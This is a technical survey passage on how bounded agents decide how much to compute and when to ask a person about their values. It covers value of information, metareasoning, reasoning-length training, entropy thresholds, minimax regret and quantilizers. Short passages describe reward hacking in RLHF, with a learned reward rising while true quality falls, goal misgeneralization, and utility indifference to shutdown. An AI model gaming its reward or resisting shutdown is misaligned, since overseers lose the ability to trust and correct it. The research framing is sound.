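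Standard decision theory cannot account for this kind of gain, because it assumes that people already know everything that follows logically from what they know. Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. I. J. Good's solution was to let probabilities change through thought alone, so the bettor can give each possible digit a probability of one in ten until she has computed the answer.

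Good's theorem applies to thinking that uses no time or other resources, but only if the agent's current estimates equal the average of the estimates it expects to reach by thinking. Icard notes that the estimates used in practice routinely violate this condition but are often close enough to help. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello, which chose its computations using such estimates, searched 13 times more efficiently than the standard method.

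### The metalevel decision process

An agent usually has to choose a whole series of computations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, model this as a metalevel decision process, a sequential decision problem about thinking rather than about the outside world:

- A state consists of the results of all computations so far, which determine the agent's current estimate of each act's utility.
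- The available actions are further computations and stopping.
- Each computation costs c, and stopping earns the highest of the current estimates.

The value of a policy is the expected utility of the act it finally chooses, minus c times the expected number of computations.

In their main example, an act either succeeds or fails, and the agent simulates it to estimate how often it succeeds. If every success rate is equally likely at first, the estimate after s successes in n simulations is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the alternative is an act that succeeds exactly half the time, and each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations.

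More generally, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the original storage room, perfect information is worth 4.6, so an agent that loses 0.1 per computation should perform at most 46 on average. It may perform many more in a particular case. Suppose the uncertain act succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure then leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. If c is small enough, the best policy can be to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, however long that takes. An unlucky agent can therefore lose more by computing than the decision was worth, even under the best policy.

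An option whose value the agent already knows can affect which other option it should investigate first. Suppose one act is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, the two values of each act are equally likely, and investigating either act subtracts 0.2 from the total value. If a third option is certain to be worth 0, the agent should start with the first act, which gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third option is certain to be worth 1, the agent should start with the second act, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first.

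Choosing computations differs from a bandit problem partly because trying a poor option in a bandit problem loses real reward, whereas simulating a poor act takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The usual rule for tree search comes from bandit problems, and Hay and colleagues argue that it explores poor-looking acts too little and gives the agent no reason to stop. They changed a Go program to use VOI estimates when choosing which first moves to simulate and when to stop. On a small board, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original.

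The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to assume the next computation is the last. Like one-step VOI, this can make the agent stop too early. Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy allows any number of further computations, but only about one act at a time. In a test with 25 acts, it did much better than the other methods.

The blinkered policy requires each computation to concern a single act, which makes it a poor fit for learning values. If the agent works out that the owner is probably sentimental, it has to change its ratings of almost every act.

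### Choosing how to choose

Comparing "calculate VOI" with "always ask" also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to make that comparison. Savage suspected that any formal attempt to treat calculation as an act would lead to an endless regress. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had raised a similar problem in 1949. If acting intelligently requires thinking about how to act, then thinking intelligently seems to require thinking about how to think.

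One reply is to stop at a fixed level. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of a programmer who spends ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to run an exact calculation or an approximate one that takes hours. Those ten minutes are short enough to ignore.

Icard turns the example into a small decision problem. A scientist has to tell the authorities whether roads will be icy. An exact calculation costs 2.5 and has a 40% chance of producing an answer, which is then right 90% of the time. A simulation also costs 2.5 and is right 75% of the time. For a further 1, the scientist can find out in advance whether the exact calculation will work. With Icard's payoffs, reporting ice without any calculation is worth −2.5, attempting the exact calculation −0.4, simulating 1.25, and checking first 2.35. (Icard gives lower figures for the last two because of a slip in the arithmetic, but checking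 first is still best.)

Hacking's reply works only if the highest-level decision takes little computation, which Icard points out may not always be true. He suggests giving the agent a simple monitor that chooses between thinking and acting, both at the start and after each period of thought. The monitor responds to a few cues, such as how much is at stake, without deliberating. The agent can then reason about its own reasoning at as many levels as it likes, because the monitor can end the process at any point.

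In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) instead model an agent as choosing an algorithm. Her utility depends on both the algorithm's output and its complexity, such as how long it runs. Suppose she earns $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and earns $1 for passing. If the number is large and she has no computer, her best choice may be the algorithm that just says "pass". To represent her uncertainty about whether a number is prime, the model includes states in which a prime number is not prime.

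The agent then has three algorithms to choose from. "Always ask" is worth 0.3, "never ask" is worth 0, and "calculate VOI" is worth 0.8 minus the utility lost by calculating. The agent has to choose one before it knows the input. Otherwise some algorithm would always give the right answer at once. For example, if the input is a number and the problem is a yes-or-no question about it, either "say yes" or "say no" is correct and takes no time.

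In this model, information that only makes a calculation easier also has value. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number worth $1 million in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so its ordinary VOI seems to be zero. But if there is time for only 2²⁰ attempts, about a million, the hint raises the chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty. A value learner might benefit in the same way if someone told it which five of its 50 possible acts were worth comparing.

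However, the agent needs beliefs about how long each algorithm will run and how good its answer will be. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that forming these beliefs also takes computation, and their model assumes that this work is already done. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) includes resource use in expected utility itself by deriving a conversion rate between utility and information. The agent then doesn't have to decide separately how much to think, but finding the policy that maximizes this modified expected utility can still take computation.

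### How hard the choice is

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) study an agent that can pause at any step to improve its plan. The costs of thinking and acting are measured on the same scale, and the world may change while the agent thinks. Deciding when to pause is metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Lin and colleagues prove that solving this problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner until it finishes.

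They nevertheless conclude that exact metareasoning is impractical for three reasons. It takes noticeably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent would also have to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning. Setting up the metareasoning problem may require running the planner to the end, which metareasoning is meant to avoid. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress.

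Other versions of the problem are harder. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that dividing thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, and that dividing it among several possible acts is NP-hard even when each act is very simple to evaluate. In their third problem, which is the closest to learning values, the agent has a limited number of computations or observations with which to find out the true state of the world. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general. That is consistent with the result of Lin and colleagues, who measure difficulty relative to the length of a full list of the possible states, which may be exponentially long.

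Lin and colleagues' approximate method assumes that the agent will think for at most one more step. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, and the bound falls as the planner runs. The method assumes that the next drop will be no larger than the last, then estimates how likely that drop is to change which action looks best.

They tested the method on windy grids of 10,000 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal. The starting plan cost between 1.8 and 11 times as much as the best plan, depending on the grid. In the simplest setting, where this ratio was above 10, the method beat the best-tuned version of each simpler rule. It did poorly on a grid where the wind blew the agent away from the goal while it was thinking. There, thinking for one to three steps at the start and then following the plan was close to optimal, while the method occasionally got stuck.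 Looking ahead more than one step of thinking made the method perform worse because its prediction errors accumulated.

### Learning when to stop

Much of this work can take place before the agent faces a decision. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, present Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), which learns from practice how to estimate the value of computation. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of continuing in the best way, before costs, lies between two quantities. It is at least the one-step VOI of the next computation and at most the value of perfect information. BMPS interpolates between them:

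Estimated value = w₁ × (one-step VOI) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about what this computation concerns) − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because the agent may need to run more computations later. BMPS tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that produce the highest reward.

The same idea works for questions to the owner. At a probability of 0.02, asking her has a one-step VOI of zero, and perfect information is worth 0.92. The true value of being able to ask her and then her sister is between the two, at 0.35. An agent that put a weight of 0.4 on perfect information would estimate that value at 0.37 and ask if each question cost 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, it would estimate only 0.02 and correctly discard the box.

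Callaway and colleagues tested BMPS on three problems. In the first, the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. It gained 1 if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. BMPS never did more than 5.2% worse than the optimal policy. When the penalty for each piece of evidence was low enough that the optimal policy gathered more than one, BMPS did 20% better on average than the policy that treated each computation as the last.

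In the second problem, the agent chose among two to five options after simulating them. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree, where each computation revealed the reward at one point. The table shows average reward after subtracting the penalty for computing. For the tree, this average is per move.

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
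| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Treat each computation as the last | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On trees small enough for an exact solution, BMPS earned 98.4% of the optimal reward.

The best weights depended on the penalty for each computation. In the first problem, the value of perfect information had the largest weight when the penalty was very small, and one-step VOI had all the weight when the penalty was large. This makes sense, because an agent that can justify only one more computation should treat it as the last.

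Another test counted the time spent on metareasoning. A simulated emergency manager had 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each evacuation cost 1, and failing to evacuate a badly hit city cost 20. A weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 24 hours, while BMPS needed only a few milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. This overhead took the time of at most one simulation, and BMPS led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

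The comparison leaves out training, which happens once, before the emergency. It also depends on simulations being slow. Deciding whether to compute takes a few milliseconds, which helps an agent little if it can calculate one-step VOI in two milliseconds, but helps more if it needs a language model to simulate 25 exchanges. In BMPS, the time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The method also assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its own computations.

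### Language models that decide how long to think

Reasoning models, language models that write out their thinking before they answer, must choose how much to compute for every request. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of what these models spent on generating text, and that raising the effort setting often improved accuracy only slightly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) argues that reasoning models also divide their computation poorly among questions.

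C. Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues addressed this by training models directly on the value of computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reward they used for a piece of reasoning z about a question x with the correct answer y:

Reward = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × length of z

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty for each token (a fragment of text). With natural logarithms and γ = 0.001, raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 justifies up to 693 tokens, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 justifies only 95. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

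Other methods make the decision before or during the reasoning. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, gave models several problems to solve within one token limit. They trained the models to predict how much reasoning each problem would need and to skip those not worth attempting, then used reinforcement learning to improve how the models divided their tokens. In mathematics, this raised scores by up to 417% over the strongest alternative using the same model, although a low original score can make such a percentage large. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and reassesses the value of further reasoning as the model works. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) reports higher accuracy than two tree-search methods with fewer tokens.

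Better metareasoning can lead an agent to think more. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly chose what to work on next, using three leading models on four benchmarks. It beat a version that didn't make this choice explicitly in every matched comparison at the main budgets. But it also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

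These methods are hard to apply to learning what someone values. More thinking can't always replace asking the owner, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings didn't make a model better at deciding when to ask. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward also doesn't account for the stakes, so a mistake about which papers to shred counts no more than a mistake about a film. Calculating the reward also requires a correct answer during training, which is available for a mathematics problem but often isn't for a person's preferences.

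## Value learning by simpler rules

An agent that manages its thinking well still needs a way to estimate what a question is worth. Many systems skip that estimate and follow a simpler rule for when to ask and how to act. Some of these rules measure the agent's uncertainty without checking whether it matters to the decision. Others don't weight candidate utility functions by probability.

### Asking the most informative question

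The closest substitute for VOI is expected information gain. *BED-LLM* calculates it for a question q as

EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σ_U b(U) × H(answer | U)

where H is entropy, here in bits. H(answer) measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The sum measures how hard it would be to predict if the agent already knew the right utility function. That remaining uncertainty comes from human error, so it has nothing to teach the agent.

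In the storage room, the owner would say "keep them" with probability 0.26, so her answer has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Because she is right only 80% of the time, 0.722 bits would remain even if the agent knew what she wanted. Her answer therefore carries about 0.10 bits and is worth 2.6. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether she likes her mugs on the left or the right shelf. It thinks both are equally likely, and she would answer without error. That answer carries 1 bit but is worth nothing, because it doesn't help the agent decide what to do with the papers.

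Suppose the agent can ask one question and loses 1 by asking it. If it ranks questions by information gain, it asks about the mugs, discards the papers and earns 4. It would have earned 6.6 by asking about the papers. Even if her answers about mugs were only 80% reliable, they would provide 0.28 bits, and the question about mugs would still rank first.

The rule saves computation because the agent doesn't have to find the best act after each possible answer. With 20 yes/no questions, 1,000 particles and 50 acts, it takes roughly a fiftieth as much computation as one-step VOI. But the agent still needs a posterior and a model of the human.

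Information gain works well when reducing uncertainty is the whole task, as in Twenty Questions. BED-LLM has a language model propose possible solutions, removes those that conflict with earlier answers, treats the rest as equally likely, and asks the question with the highest information gain. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals and 86 of 100 celebrities with this method, and 45 of each when it chose its own questions.

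A common shortcut is to choose questions by the entropy of their answers, H(answer), alone. This can waste a turn on a question whose answer would be hard to predict even if the agent already knew what it was trying to learn. In BED-LLM's illustration, asking whether a mystery celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain if the agent knew who the celebrity was. In a task to learn a user's taste in films, choosing questions by answer entropy did no better than letting the model choose.

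Some methods try to gather only information that bears on the decision. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent seeking information about rewards may ask about situations it already knows to avoid. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares only the policies that could still be best. If all of them visit a place about equally often, learning the reward there can't help the agent choose between them.

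This would stop the agent from asking about mugs, but information about the best act can still be worth little. Suppose the agent must also decide whether to fold or roll the towels. The owner is equally likely to prefer either, and the difference to her is 0.1. A reliable answer carries 1 bit about the best act but is worth only 0.05. *Information Directed Reward Learning* therefore also accounts for how much the returns of the competing policies differ, which brings it closer to VOI. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats information as a means to reward. But entropy remains a popular substitute for VOI. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for choosing among designs with several competing objectives, scores questions about preferences by their expected reduction in entropy per unit of cost.

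### Stopping at a threshold

Information gain ranks questions but gives the agent no reason to stop asking. Designers often add a fixed threshold, so that the agent stops once the entropy of its beliefs is low enough or its confidence is high enough.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses a threshold to decide when a small language model should hand a question to a larger one. The small model answers several times, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the entropy is above the threshold, the larger model takes over. The threshold is the average entropy of the questions the small model got right in a set of 15 examples. An agent could use the same method to decide when to consult a person, but some correct answers will have above-average entropy, so the agent would sometimes ask when it was already right.

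The best threshold depends on how much utility the agent loses by asking a question and how much is at stake. Suppose the agent in the storage room can ask one person after another whether the owner wants the papers, and each person is independently right 80% of the time. The table shows the agent's expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by asking.

| Rule | Each question costs 1 | Each question costs 0.1 |
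|---|---|---|
| Act when 90% sure | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Act when 95% sure | 6.50 | 8.24 |
| Act when 99% sure | 5.56 | 8.93 |
| One-step VOI | 6.60 | 8.10 |

The agent starts out 90% sure that the owner doesn't want the papers, so with the lowest threshold it discards them immediately. Of the three thresholds, 95% works best when the penalty for asking a question is high, and 99% works best when it is low. When the penalty is low, both thresholds also do better than one-step VOI, which stops asking too early.

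An entropy threshold can also make the agent ask a question when the answer is worth nothing. The agent's entropy is 0.47 bits whether the probability that the owner wants the papers is 0.1 or 0.9, and it is highest at 0.5. One person's answer is worth 2.6 at 0.1, but nothing at 0.5 or 0.9, where the agent would store the box whatever that person said. Any threshold low enough to make the agent ask at 0.1 also makes it ask at 0.5 and 0.9.

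Dong and colleagues call confidence thresholds brittle, and other recent results support this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three uncertainty thresholds with five language models on two tests of when to ask for clarification. It scored them by F1, which is high only if the agent asks when it should and rarely asks when it shouldn't. On a version of the online shopping test WebShop, average F1 was 0.46 at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 but only 0.29 at 0.75. On simulated household tasks, it fell from 0.71 at the lowest threshold to 0.50 at the highest. No threshold was best for every model and test.

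A model's stated confidence can also be badly wrong. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave more than 50% confidence to 85% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 92% on another. Training the model to report its confidence more accurately reduced these figures to 13% and 4%. But accurate confidence isn't always useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. If such an agent asked only when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold, it would either ask every time or never ask.

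### Disagreement within an ensemble

An agent with several reward models can ask a person when the models disagree. *AERO* (2026), a method for training language models with a limited number of human judgments, counts each ensemble model's preferred response as a vote and measures the entropy of the votes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes two main uses of disagreement: choosing which comparisons to show people, and lowering the reward for outputs on which the models disagree.

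Votes don't measure how much better one option is than another under each model. Suppose discarding the papers is better than storing them by 6 units under four of five equally weighted models, and storing them is better under the fifth. The entropy of the votes is 0.72 bits whatever the fifth model's margin. If that margin is 1 unit, finding out which model is right is worth 0.2 units. If it is 46 units, the same information is worth 4.8 units.

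Training five large networks takes a lot of computation, so recent systems often share most of the network. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) leaves one language model unchanged and trains several small "heads" that turn its internal representation of a response into a reward. The average of these rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses a similar design, whose heads add only 20,480 trainable parameters to a 9.34-gigabyte model. Heads trained in the same way still gave meaningfully different rewards to the same responses, but these differences can't reflect anything the shared model fails to represent.

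Disagreement may also be a poor guide to which questions are informative. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of representing uncertainty about a reward model. Each method could request 60 comparisons in each of 12 simulated control tasks. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random questions with at least one method.

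The simulated people in these tasks followed the assumed human model. When Zhou and Biyik used judgments from many real people instead, none of the methods predicted those judgments well, probably because the people's preferences differed.

### Keeping a range of probabilities

A bounded agent that doesn't trust any single probability it calculates can keep a set of probability functions and work out the highest and lowest expected utility of each act. If the same act is best throughout the set, the agent takes it. If the best act varies across the set, and the gap between the bounds is large compared with the utility lost by asking a question, the agent looks for more information.

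Suppose the agent can say only that the probability that the owner wants the papers is between 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.05, discarding them is worth 7.5 and storing them 4.1, so discarding is better by 3.4. At 0.2, discarding is worth 0 and storing 4.4, so storing is better by 4.4. A question that reduces the total value by 1 therefore looks worthwhile. If the range were 0.01 to 0.05, discarding would be better throughout, and the agent would discard the papers without asking.

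This rule responds to stakes and lets the agent allow for its own errors. If it knows roughly how far its approximate posterior could be from the exact one, it can include every posterior within that distance. But a large gap doesn't guarantee that a question will help, because the owner might be guessing, and her answer would then leave the range as wide as before.

New evidence can even widen the range, an effect called dilation. In the earlier case of two labelled boxes, one of letters and one of bills, the agent is exactly 50% sure that the letters are on the left but has no idea how likely the labels are to be right. If it reads "letters" on the left-hand box, the probability that the letters are there becomes the probability that the label is right, which could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that judges each act by its lowest expected utility might therefore refuse to read a free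 label.

### Learning a single reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method for training language models, usually replaces the posterior with one estimate. People compare pairs of responses, and a program fits a reward r to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The finished system doesn't need to store candidate utility functions or calculate VOI. It may still ask questions if the people who compared its responses liked being asked, but it does so out of a learned habit, without estimating the value of each answer.

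The fitted reward can lose information about stakes. Suppose 40% of owners want their old papers, and all owners correctly report which act they prefer. The fitted reward is then higher for discarding than for storing by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But with the utilities from the storage room example, discarding is worth −10 on average and storing 4.8. The fitted reward favors the wrong act because each comparison counts once, whether the wrong choice would lose the owner 6 units of utility or 46.

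*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that agents usually treat the trained reward model's predictions as the truth, and proposes reducing rewards where human judgments vary. The danger of not reducing them grows as training continues. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) describe a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a stronger reward model in place of people's real preferences. As training went on, the learned reward's score kept rising, while the stronger model's score peaked and then fell.

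### Minimizing the worst regret

An agent can also keep a set of possible utility functions without assigning them probabilities. The regret of an act under one of these functions is how much worse it is than the best act. The minimax regret rule chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimize max over U of [ maxₐ′ U(a′) − U(a) ]

Leonard Savage described this rule in 1951, though he didn't endorse it. In the storage room, discarding the papers has a regret of 46 if the owner wants them, while storing them has a regret of 6 if she doesn't. The agent therefore stores the box, and would do so even if the chance that she wanted the papers were one in a million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

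A related rule, maximin, chooses the act with the best worst case. A utility function under which everything goes badly can determine its choice, even if the acts differ little under that function. Suppose the set also includes an owner who would rate discarding at −50 and storing at −51. Maximin now selects discarding, because the worst case for discarding is better by 1. Minimax regret still selects storing, because storing has a regret of only 1 under the new function.

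*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to agents that act over many steps. The agent knows an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It asks yes/no questions, such as whether a reward is at least 5, and each answer tightens one of the bounds. If the largest regret of its plan is δ, no other plan can do better by more than δ under any reward function within the bounds, so the agent can stop asking once δ is small enough.

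Their algorithm alternates between computing the best plan against the reward functions found so far and searching for a new reward function under which that plan has even more regret. The search can be slow because it requires a yes/no variable for every combination of situation and action, or 5,000 variables for the small model of a house with 1,000 situations and five actions. Regan and Boutilier also tested a faster approximation that lets these variables take fractional values, but it gives only a lower bound on the regret.

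Maximin is often easier to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a plan's total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards. If linear constraints define the set of possible rewards, an efficient algorithm can find the worst one for a given plan.

Wang and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty of minimax regret by treating each request to a language model separately. They assume that the errors in the reward model's scores for the possible responses add up to at most δ. If the reward model scores two responses at 1 and 0.6, and δ = 1, the policy that minimizes the worst expected regret gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%. A policy that maximized worst-case reward would give each half the time, even though one scored higher. As δ grows, the first policy also approaches an even split.

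In their experiments, training with an approximate version of this rule reached a peak score of 1.43 on a separate reward model that stood in for human preferences. GRPO and PPO, two standard algorithms that treated the learned reward as correct, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and the worst-case method reached 0.79. The result suggests that regret is a better basis for caution than worst-case reward, but the evaluation used a reward model, not people.

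Minimax regret can also help when the training situations make two goals look alike. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse learning to find cheese in mazes where it is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is rarely anywhere else, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets almost the best possible average reward. Training that searches for mazes with high regret finds ones where the cheese is elsewhere, which exposes the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax regret optimum performs well in any mix of mazes from the set being searched, although practical methods didn't always find such a policy. Their agent receives a correct reward signal during training, so the result doesn't cover uncertainty about what the reward should be.

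All these guarantees depend on which reward functions are in the set. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observed behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function, some way of planning would produce that behaviour. If the set contains all reward functions within fixed limits, every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under one of them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because a person who competently pursues a goal can behave identically to one who incompetently pursues its opposite, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

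Answers that may be wrong create another problem. An 80% reliable answer can't rule out either kind of owner, so a careful minimax agent would learn nothing from it. If the agent treats the answer as certain, it may remove the true utility function from the set, and then its guarantee no longer holds.

### Caution, random choice and fixed rules

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a written objective as evidence about what its designer wanted. The method assumes that the objective probably leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a cleaning robot in an office where all the paper is scrap and gives it one point for each box of paper it clears. This objective fits both a designer who wants old letters destroyed and one who wants them kept, because the office contained no letters.

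When the robot finds letters in a house, it considers a sample of utility functions that fit the written objective and chooses the act whose worst case across them is best. In the storage room, that means storing the box. The original method starts from a posterior, but this pessimistic planning then ignores how probable each sampled function is. If every available act is unfamiliar, each may be disastrous under some utility function, leaving the robot no safe choice.

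An agent with an ensemble can apply a milder form of pessimism by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each act's average score. In the storage room, discarding averages 5 with a standard deviation of 15, and storing averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the agent subtracts one standard deviation, storing scores 3.6 and discarding scores −10. If it subtracts a twentieth of one, discarding still scores higher. The designer has to choose the multiple, much like a threshold.

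Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how hard an agent optimizes. The designer chooses a base distribution of fairly safe actions, such as what people usually do, and a fraction q. The agent ranks the actions by its estimate of utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If people do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000, even if its utility estimate rates the disaster highly. A maximizer with the same mistaken estimate might do it every time.

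The guarantee does not ensure that the chosen action is good, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires a particular combination of ten choices, and the agent quantilizes each one separately, the combination may become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. A quantilizer also has no special reason to ask questions, and does so only if asking is among the base actions and ranks high enough.

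The simplest option is a fixed rule, such as "ask before anything irreversible". In the storage room, this rule makes the agent ask before shredding the papers. But like the policy of always asking, it makes the agent ask even when no answer could change the decision.

The rule also depends on what counts as irreversible. The agent could put the box beside the bins, where the owner could still retrieve it, and let the refuse collectors take it away. Waiting can be irreversible too, for example if the papers are getting damp. Designers can also build in deference by rule. Utility indifference, for example, gives an agent the same utility whether or not people shut it down.

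### Why these rules suit bounded agents

With most of these rules, the designer can predict how much computation a decision will take. An agent with five reward heads always runs all five, and a threshold rule needs one comparison. The computation needed for exact VOI grows with the number of acts, questions and future answers. Minimax regret is the main exception, since it can take longer to compute than an expected utility.

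The rules can also save memory. A fixed rule takes a few lines, and a reward model stays the same size however many people contribute to it. Zhou and Biyik's preferred method keeps a Gaussian over only 200 parameters and updates it from the latest answer without storing earlier ones. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, which had to retrain on all the answers after each new one.

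Quantilizers, fixed rules and pessimism do not need a model of how a person would answer each question. This is an advantage when nobody trusts the available model, although someone still has to choose the base distribution, the list of irreversible acts or the set of utility functions.

Simple measures are also easy to train into a neural network. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates answers to several possible questions, selects the question with the highest information gain and uses the result as training data. Li and colleagues trained language models to imitate an agent that chose questions by information gain, so the trained models could ask without calculating it. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, used two networks that never compute a posterior. The first chooses what to observe and is rewarded when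 the second correctly predicts the hidden fact.

Satsangi and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, this reward differs from negative entropy by at most −1 + ln(e + n − 1), where n is the number of possible facts. For two possible facts the limit is 0.31, compared with a maximum entropy of 0.69. For 100 it is 3.6, compared with 4.6, so the approximation can be poor. In the storage room example, the best prediction is that the owner doesn't want the papers, whichever answer she gives. That prediction is right 90% of the time whether or not the agent asks, so an agent trained on this reward would see no benefit in asking.

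Training on information gain can go wrong too. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model when a question and its answer raise the probability of the user's true goal. If the simulated user reveals the goal no matter what the model asks, the model gets high rewards for vague questions and doesn't learn to ask useful ones.

### What the agent gives up

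The clearest drawback of the simpler rules is that some ignore the stakes. If every utility in the storage room were 100 times as large, the answer would be worth 260 instead of 2.6, but the entropy of the posterior, the agent's confidence and the votes of an ensemble would stay the same. Minimax regret and pessimism respond to the size of a possible loss but not to its probability, so a remote possibility can determine the agent's choice.

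A VOI agent stops asking questions when it expects no answer to help enough to justify asking. An agent that uses information gain can nearly always learn a little more, so its designer has to choose a stopping point. Without a good stopping point, the agent asks too many questions, as the information-gain version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant did.

The agent's choices may also be less consistent over time. Suppose a minimax regret agent in the storage room can also sell the papers, which is worth 60 if the owner doesn't want them and −200 if she does. Selling has a maximum regret of 206, so the agent won't sell. But the new option raises the maximum regret of storing to 56 and of discarding to 50, so the agent, which used to store the box, now discards it. An agent that maximizes expected utility never changes its ranking of two acts just because a third becomes available.

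*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another, while an accurate estimate of someone's utility function can be reused when the options change. The difference matters for an assistant that asks about papers today and has to deal with photographs tomorrow.

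The agent can also lose the guarantee of Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want the papers or not. With no further information, a minimax regret agent stores them, which is worth 5. If it first hears a free answer that is right 80% of the time and treats it as certain, following that answer is worth only 2.8, because the agent sometimes discards papers the owner wants. Agents that use information gain or thresholds keep the guarantee for free questions if they update correctly and then choose the best act. But when questions aren't free, these agents can do worse than if they had acted at once, as with the question about the mugs, while a one-step VOI agent with correct beliefs can't do worse on average.

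Someone who prefers the simpler rules can reply that an agent with an approximate posterior has already lost much of the advantage of VOI reasoning. If it drops an unlikely candidate, it ignores what is at stake if that candidate is correct. If its beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule, Good's theorem doesn't apply, and if it overestimates VOI, it asks too many questions. A well-chosen threshold can also beat one-step VOI, as it did when questions cost 0.1.

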